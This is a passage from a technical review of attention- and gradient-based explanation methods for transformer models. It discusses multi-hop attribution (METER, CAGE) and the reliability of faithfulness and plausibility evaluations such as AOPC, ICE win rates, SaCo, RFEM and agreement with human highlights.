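
A map of one layer shows information moving directly from one token to another, but not where the first token got it or where it goes next. *METER*, a set of 4,145 passages with multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, shows how much this limitation can matter.

Each passage has three questions. One asks what caused something, one asks what would follow from a new action, and one asks what would have happened if the past had been different. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, took 500 items and marked the evidence in each passage by hand. They then averaged the score between blocks of the prompt as Wang and colleagues had done, with absolute values taken before adding up the heads. Here are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the layers:

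| Message | Causes, correct | Causes, wrong | New action, correct | New action, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to chosen option | .169 | .125 | .114 | .094 |
| Rest of passage to chosen option | .095 | .126 | .086 | .086 |
| Question to chosen option | .251 | .216 | .266 | .238 |
| Chosen option to final position | .469 | .494 | .504 | .546 |
| All other pairs | .017 | .039 | .030 | .037 |

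When the model chose the wrong cause, the evidence had contributed less to its choice and the rest of the passage had contributed more. This fits the mistakes, which were mostly true but irrelevant statements from the passage. But each column adds up to one, so the evidence's share could have shrunk only because another contribution grew.

Li and colleagues also blocked the options from attending to the evidence. Doing this in layers 1 to 24 cut accuracy on causes from 0.827 to 0.579, which confirms the map for causes. Accuracy on new actions stayed at about 0.53. This doesn't fit the map well, because in correct answers about new actions the evidence still had about two thirds of the share it had for causes. Blocking the later layers changed nothing.

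Li and colleagues conclude that the model answers the harder questions from its own knowledge and makes little use of the passage. But evidence from the passage could also reach the options through the question's tokens, because the prompt gives the passage first, then the question, then the options. Blocking the direct hop from the passage to the options leaves this route open. Consistent with this, the share from the question to the option was slightly higher for new actions than for causes. Distinguishing the two explanations would require blocking the hop from evidence to question as well. Repeating the evidence in the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new actions from 53.4 to 55.2 per cent, so the model can make at least some use of it.

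The same gap exists in the account of label words. The map shows strong information flow from a review to its label word in early layers, and from the label word to the final position in deep layers, but these two links may not form a single route. The content of the review might reach the final position through the line break after the label, while the label word passes on only its own identity. Both links would still score highly, because each affects the output by some route. Zheng and colleagues' patching tests this more directly, since it moves the contents of the label positions and checks whether the rule moves with them.

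CheferCAM multiplies the maps through the layers, which automatically joins the hops between tokens. However, this method counts the effect of later layers twice and assumes that a token passes on everything it has gathered in fixed proportions.

### Attribution graphs over generated text

In long answers, the prompt can also influence later text through what the model has already written. If the model works out a subtotal in its first sentence and uses it in its third, the numbers in the prompt affect the third sentence partly through the first. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that existing methods usually keep only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token.

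Their method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that can explain one prediction. It scores the influence of all earlier text on each generated sentence, replaces negative scores with zero and rescales each sentence's scores to sum to one. With these numbers in a matrix A, the total influence over all routes is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² covers routes through one intermediate sentence, A³ routes through two, and so on.

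Suppose a prompt has two sentences, a and b. The model's first sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from a and 0.1 from b. Its second sentence, the answer, gets 0.1 from a, 0.3 from b and 0.6 from the first sentence. Judged by direct influence, b matters three times as much as a. With the route through the first sentence included, the order changes:

a: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

b: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

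Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with five attribution methods. One of these multiplies attention weights by integrated gradients, which makes it a relative of gradient-weighted attention. In the deletion test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original output. For coverage, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and counted how many of the necessary sentences got roughly an equal share of the credit. These are the results for three of the methods on Llama 3 8B:

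| Attribution method | Deletion, direct only (lower is better) | Deletion, CAGE | Coverage, direct only (higher is better) | Coverage, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | .474 | .412 | .160 | .151 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | .470 | .418 | .148 | .153 |
| Erasing one sentence at a time | .341 | .307 | .262 | .437 |

Following the routes improved every deletion result and 17 of the 20 coverage results, but the underlying method often matters more. On this model, erasing sentences did better using only direct influence than attention times integrated gradients did using the whole graph. Part of erasure's lead in the deletion test arises because the method and the test both replace sentences with the same end-of-text token. With direct influence only, multiplying integrated gradients by attention lowered coverage scores on all four models.

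CAGE traces routes between sentences but not between layers, and Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation. Because each sentence's scores sum to one, all the credit goes to the prompt, even for a fact that came from the model's training. The graph also assumes that a sentence passes on influence from its sources in the same proportions as it received it. If the answer in the example used only the part of the first sentence that came from b, CAGE would still give most of the credit to a.

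## How well the explanations predict the model's behaviour

AttCAT's AOPC on IMDB film reviews fell from .528 in its own paper to .371 when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht reran it, and Transformer Attribution's fell from .421 to .355. Such shifts are larger than most gaps between competing methods, so a ranking of methods is of little use until we know what causes the scores to change.

### The same method in two papers

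AttCAT's score didn't fall on every dataset:

| Dataset | AOPC in AttCAT's own paper | AOPC in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .371 | .405 |
| Amazon | .457 | .427 |
| Yelp | .473 | .431 |
| IMDB | .528 | .371 |

The two teams explained different BERT classifiers, and this alone can change AOPC a great deal. Suppose two classifiers both assign a review a 0.98 probability of being negative, and both rely on the same words. When the whole review is replaced with mask tokens, the first assigns "negative" a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.9. Masking has lowered the probability by 0.48 for the first classifier and by only 0.08 for the second. If the difference arose because the later team ran AttCAT badly, we would expect all four scores to fall.

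The average drop of .528 on IMDB is a little odd. It means that the original label kept an average probability of at most .472, and since IMDB has only two classes, the classifier favoured the opposite label on average after masking. The remaining words may have expressed the opposite sentiment, or the classifier may lean towards one label whenever it sees many masks. The score also depends on which reviews were used, since the verdict often appears more than once in a long review, and on whether words were masked or deleted. The published scores don't show which of these factors caused the difference.

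AttCAT stayed ahead of Transformer Attribution on IMDB, but its lead shrank from .107 to .016. A table from one paper can support a ranking of the methods on the classifiers in that paper, at least where the gaps are large, but scores from two papers don't belong in one ranking.

Even the scale of the scores can differ between papers. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) measures "comprehensiveness", which is also an average drop in probability. Its formula adds up the drops after masking 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens, but divides the sum by five rather than three, so a ranking that took the probability from 1 to 0 at the first step would score only .6.

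Within a single paper, every method at least faces the same classifier and texts. This makes Eggen and colleagues' results a useful outside check on gradient-weighted attention. They reran Grad-SAM on public BERT classifiers and compared it with a version that uses only the classification token's row of each map (higher is better):

| Scores | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .070 | .039 | .020 |
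| Attention weights, [CLS] row | .134 | .133 | .087 |
| Grad-SAM | .152 | .115 | .086 |
| Clipped gradient-weighted attention, [CLS] row | .227 | .236 | .144 |
| SHAP | .219 | .178 | .163 |

Multiplying the [CLS] row by its clipped gradients improved the score by more than 60 per cent on every dataset, so the benefit of using gradients held up when another team tested it. Grad-SAM mostly lost its advantage over plain attention in that test, doing no better on AG News and worse on IMDB. Grad-SAM also includes attention between other tokens, which seems to add more noise than information to the ranking.

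Eggen and colleagues present the [CLS] version as a Shapley value method, but note that its values are the original scores rescaled, because it uses the same kind of additive payoff as the flow scores. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on masked inputs, is a more independent comparison. It did worse on IMDB in the table but better when the classifier was given only the top 20 per cent of tokens, with an F1 score of .859 against .812.

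### What deletion does to an input

A deletion test uses a model's output on a damaged input to infer what the model used in the intact one. This inference may fail because models are rarely trained on reviews with half the words missing, and their confidence may drop sharply for that reason alone.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, removed pixels from one photograph of a linnet, a tenth at a time, in the order given by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention and by random scores. In all three cases, the classifier's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30 per cent of the pixels were gone and hardly changed after that, so the AOPC scores were similarly high. Across whole datasets, random scores sometimes beat Transformer Attribution and AttCAT on the standard measures.

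One likely reason is that the random scores differ from pixel to pixel. Removing a random tenth of the pixels leaves holes all over the picture, whereas removing the highest-scoring tenth in a smooth heatmap may take out only a bird's head. The scattered holes do more damage, even though the random ranking contains no information.

Comparing the two orders of removal helps with this, because a random ranking should do equally well in both. Reporting only one order can be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that, on all three of their datasets, integrated gradients did best of all the methods when they removed the most relevant pixels first and worst when they removed the least relevant first.

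The results also depend on what replaces a deleted word. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the top-ranked words of film-review sentences and removed the rest, then did the same with random sets of words. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that preserve GPT-2's answer less well than the top-ranked words do, so 50 per cent is chance. Cutting out the other words gave attention a win rate of 59.8 per cent and gradients 52.8 per cent. Replacing each of those words with an "unknown" token gave 12.9 and 22.0 per cent, which made both rankings look much worse than chance and put gradients ahead of attention. The test used only 100 sentences, but the change is far too large to be due to the choice of sentences.

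### Equalising the information that remains

The retention and removal tests used for Grad-ELLM keep or blank out each token at random, with a probability based on its score. In the original version of these tests, the probability was the score itself. Both versions take the sizes of the scores into account, unlike deletion tests that remove a fixed share of the tokens.

Huang and Chan noticed in January 2026 that this gives an advantage to methods with generally high scores, because they keep more of the text. Their correction raises every score to the same power, α, chosen so that the average score equals a set share, π. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 would keep 0.88 tokens on average. With α = ½, they become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which keeps 1.6 tokens on average and leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per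 cent and take the area under the resulting curve.

The correction turned the retention ranking for Llama on IMDB almost upside down (higher is better in the last two columns):

| Scores | Words kept on average before correction | Retention, original | Retention, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | .138 | .590 |
| Random | 80 | .132 | .551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | .089 | .585 |
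| Last layer's attention | 17 | .052 | .603 |
| Blanking out each token in turn | 8 | .032 | .592 |

The original test had largely measured word count. In the revised test, random scores fell from second place to last, and the two worst methods became the two best.

With the information equalised, Grad-ELLM still came first on removal, but its lead shrank from more than double any other method's score to .437 against .433 for plain attention. Random scores got .412, ahead of five of the eight real methods, including integrated gradients. Huang and Chan found that the methods generally beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Either the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

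The results also depend on whether the model can redirect its attention after words are removed. The main test allows this. In another version, Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their values for the intact text, so that only the content of the missing words changed. Grad-ELLM had ranked first in the removal test on both of the smaller models. With the weights frozen, it stayed first on one but fell to seventh out of nine on the other.

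The correction does not fully work for methods that clip scores to zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If a method gives half of the tokens a score of exactly zero, it can never keep more than half of the text, whatever α is. The blanked-out token vectors are also still unnatural inputs, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

### Testing against random words

ICE, a method Basu and Chakraborty published in March 2026, centres on a comparison with random words. For each text, they keep the top 20 per cent of tokens and measure how much of the model's original confidence remains, relative to an empty input. If the model's confidence is 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty one and 0.72 for the selected words, the words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, or 79 per cent. They compare this result with those for 50 random selections of the same size.

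They do this either by deleting the other tokens (*deletion*) or by replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset (*infill*). Infill keeps the input the same length and avoids tokens that give away the label.

The tests covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English tasks and two rankings, attention and gradients, for a total of 56 combinations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50 per cent. Of these, 14 used gradients and four used attention. On SST-2, attention beat gradients for all seven models. In several sentences, the gradient ranking for Llama 3.1 selected "a" but not adjectives such as "gorgeous" and "witty".

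Nine of the 18 win rates were within five percentage points of chance, so "worse than random" is less alarming than it sounds. The larger problem is that some results depend heavily on what happens to the other words. The table gives win rates in per cent. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and task | Ranking | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
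| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | Gradient | 97.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, IMDB | Attention | 94.9 | 96.3 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention appears about as good as gradients under deletion but worse than chance under infill. The two versions of the test differ less for most combinations of model and dataset. In 23 of the 28 comparisons for attention, both versions gave results on the same side of 55 per cent, the level above which Basu and Chakraborty count a result as evidence of faithfulness. They recommend reporting both versions and treating the gap between them as uncertainty. This seems right, although the gap can be small even when both tests are flawed.

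The wording of the prompt matters about as much. Attention's win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent across five ways of asking GPT-2 for the sentiment of a sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT, which most of the text experiments on gradient-weighted attention use. For BERT, they counted how many individual texts gave a statistically significant result. On IMDB, 57.4 per cent of texts did so with gradients and 33.2 per cent with attention. On four other datasets, no texts gave a significant result with either method.

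Those zeros are weaker evidence against the explanations than they look. With 100 random selections per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 texts at once, none can be significant unless at least 50 are. A reported zero could therefore include up to 49 texts in which the explanation did better than every random selection.

ICE tests attention and gradients separately, so it doesn't directly measure methods that combine them, such as by multiplying them. Tests of those methods also need a random baseline and more than one way of removing words.

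### Matching the size of a score to the size of its effect

A heatmap shows more than an order. If one region is bright and another is dim, a viewer will expect the first to matter much more. Wu and colleagues test this with a coefficient called SaCo:

1. Rank the pixels by score, divide them into ten equal groups, and add up the scores in each group.
2. Replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the others intact, and record how far the classifier's confidence falls.
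3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also has the larger effect, add the difference between their scores to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
4. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs.

SaCo lies between −1 and 1, and averages zero for random scores. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The first group correctly scores higher than the other two, which adds the score differences of 3 and 5. The second group wrongly scores higher than the third, which subtracts their difference of 2. Dividing the total of 6 by the sum of the three differences, 10, gives a SaCo of 0.6.

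They tested ten methods on three vision transformers. These are the ImageNet results for seven of them, with different numbers of groups:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheferCAM | .604 | .456 | .365 |
| Transformer Attribution | .568 | .390 | .291 |
| AttCAT | .318 | .363 | .362 |
| Rollout | .337 | .245 | .196 |
| Last layer's attention | .320 | .184 | .141 |
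| Integrated gradients | .159 | .165 | .179 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | .054 | .016 | −.020 |

CheferCAM came first every time, mostly because of its gradients. With ten groups, adding gradients raised the SaCo score from .184 to .378 when the explanation used only the last layer, and from .245 to .456 when it combined all the layers. Combining the layers added only .062 without gradients and .078 with them. CheferCAM also clips, so part of the gain attributed to gradients may come from clipping. These results are good evidence for gradient-weighted attention, because SaCo works quite differently from the deletion tests that the method's developers used.

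The other methods' rankings are less stable and evidently depend heavily on the test. AttCAT came sixth out of ten with five groups, third with ten and second with twenty. Ali and colleagues' method hardly did better than random scores, although Achtibat and colleagues found it nearly level with CheferCAM on ViT-base in their deletion test.

SaCo also has weaknesses. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it, but squaring them can. Squaring the group scores in the example, from 6, 3 and 1 to 36, 9 and 1, would keep their order but raise SaCo to 0.77. Removing one group at a time also misses duplicated evidence. If a picture contains two linnets in different groups, the classifier may stay confident after losing either one, which would make both groups appear unimportant.

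Wu and colleagues found that SaCo correlated only weakly with the standard measures (0.18 to 0.22), while the standard measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. They take this as a sign that the standard measures neglect faithfulness. The low correlation alone isn't enough to establish that, because a noisy measure would also correlate weakly with the others.

### Filtering out weak attention

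*There is More to Attention* uses a method called RFEM to discard the weak values in a vision transformer's attention maps, since much of a map may be noise. RFEM multiplies the maps through the layers as rollout does, but separately for each head number, so that averaging with weak heads doesn't dilute a strong one. In each resulting map, it sets values to 1 if they are more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean, and to 0 otherwise. It then adds up the maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A variant, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients.

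The table gives the difference between the two orders of deletion, where higher is better. MexCulture contains photographs of Mexican buildings, and SALICON contains photographs of everyday scenes with several objects.

| Map | ImageNet | MexCulture | SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| One bright spot in the centre | 1.26 | 0.133 | 0.013 |
| RFEM | 8.05 | 0.64 | 0.075 |
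| RFEM-Class | 8.33 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Adding the gradient hardly changes the score on ImageNet, where most pictures have one main object, but quadruples it on SALICON. AttnLRP did slightly better than both methods on ImageNet, with 8.69. The bright spot is a useful control because it is the same for every picture and uses nothing from the model. It still scored almost as well on ImageNet as the weakest real method (1.31), because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Beating random scores is therefore too easy a test for explanations of photographs.

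RFEM's first step is hard to justify because it connects each head to the head with the same number in the next layer, and the numbering of heads is arbitrary. If we swapped heads 3 and 7 in a single layer, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, the model would behave exactly as before, but RFEM would multiply different maps together and could give a different explanation. Averaging the heads in each layer, as rollout does, avoids this problem.

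### Agreement with people

Many papers also compare explanations with human judgement, such as the words people highlight, the places they look or the outlines they draw around objects. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a model that uses the wrong evidence should disagree with people.

Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models on e-SNLI, a dataset in which people have marked the words that justify each answer. They measured the correlation between the explanations' overlap with those words and their ICE win rate. All the correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value. With roughly 350 to 500 examples per model, the test would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more.

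In *There is More to Attention*, how AttnLRP and RFEM-Class compare depends on the measure. On SALICON, their maps correlated almost equally well with maps of where people directed their attention (0.673 for AttnLRP and 0.676 for RFEM-Class). RFEM-Class did better on AUC, which rates how well a map separates the points people attended to from the rest of the picture. It scored 0.610, while AttnLRP scored 0.494, which is no better than chance. AttnLRP had the best score when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but its lead over RFEM-Class was small (0.312 against 0.321, where lower is better).

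An explainer trained on human highlights takes plausibility as its goal. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark. For each token, it receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, namely the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human highlights:

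| Test task | Random | Best existing method | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | .258 | .350 | .398 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | .387 | .356 | .468 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | .293 | .396 | .473 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks, even though a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the training highlights for SST-2 and CoLA. (People marked the test sentences.)

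On CoLA, random marking beat all twelve existing methods, but this reflects the scoring more than the methods. Mihaila had each method mark its top 15 tokens. CoLA sentences are short, so the methods must often have marked the whole sentence, which would explain why twelve very different methods all scored between .323 and .356. ExpNet could vary the number of tokens it marked. On a measure that uses only the ranking of tokens, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

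None of this shows that ExpNet is faithful. If BERT relied on a full stop to detect hate speech, people wouldn't highlight the full stop, and training would teach ExpNet to leave it out too. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly, where human reasons are most likely to match the model's. Because ExpNet receives attention weights but no gradients, it gives the same explanation for every class. Mihaila argues that deletion tests are too flawed to rely on and that agreement with people is a sounder standard. Deletion tests do have real flaws, but agreement with human highlights doesn't measure whether an explanation reflects what the model relied on.

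Object outlines bring a further problem, because someone has to decide how bright a patch must be to count as part of the object. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, found that this choice can reverse a ranking. They simplified CheferCAM's rules for cross-attention, partly by dropping the step that rescales the relevance matrices, and repeated its test on the object detector DETR. The usual cut-off comes from Otsu's method, which looks for the value that best separates bright patches from dark ones. They also tried 0.3 times that value. The table gives average precision out of 100:

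| Method | Usual cut-off | 0.3 times the usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| CheferCAM | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Simplified version | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Simplified version with the rescaling put back | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| Simplified version with absolute gradients | 8.0 | 9.1 |

The rescaling adds faint highlights on other objects. When the target was an oven, for example, CheferCAM also highlighted a pizza. With the usual cut-off, these extra highlights improve the score. Cui and colleagues conclude that such scores have little value as a reference. Their own cut-off isn't neutral either, since they chose the one whose outlines looked most like the heatmaps. But the reversal weakens the case for the rescaling step, whose apparent benefit on DETR came from the usual cut-off.

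### Different for each class, but still wrong

Producing a different map for each class is much easier than producing the correct one. If we shift a perfect map for "zebra" three patches to the left and a perfect map for "elephant" three patches to the right, the two maps still differ and may even score higher on a measure of class sensitivity, but both now highlight the wrong places.

Real methods produce subtler errors of this kind. Signed maps do poorly on pictures with a single object, and Cui and colleagues found that these maps can even highlight the background more than the object. Such a map would still change if we asked about another class.

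Pictures with two objects allow a stricter test. One could remove the patches that the "zebra" map ranks highest and check that the "zebra" score falls much more than the "elephant" score, then do the same with the "elephant" map. The shifted maps would fail because they rank the wrong patches highest. A map that highlights the grass around a zebra could still pass if the classifier relies partly on that grass, whereas comparing the map with an outline of the zebra would count the grass as a mistake.
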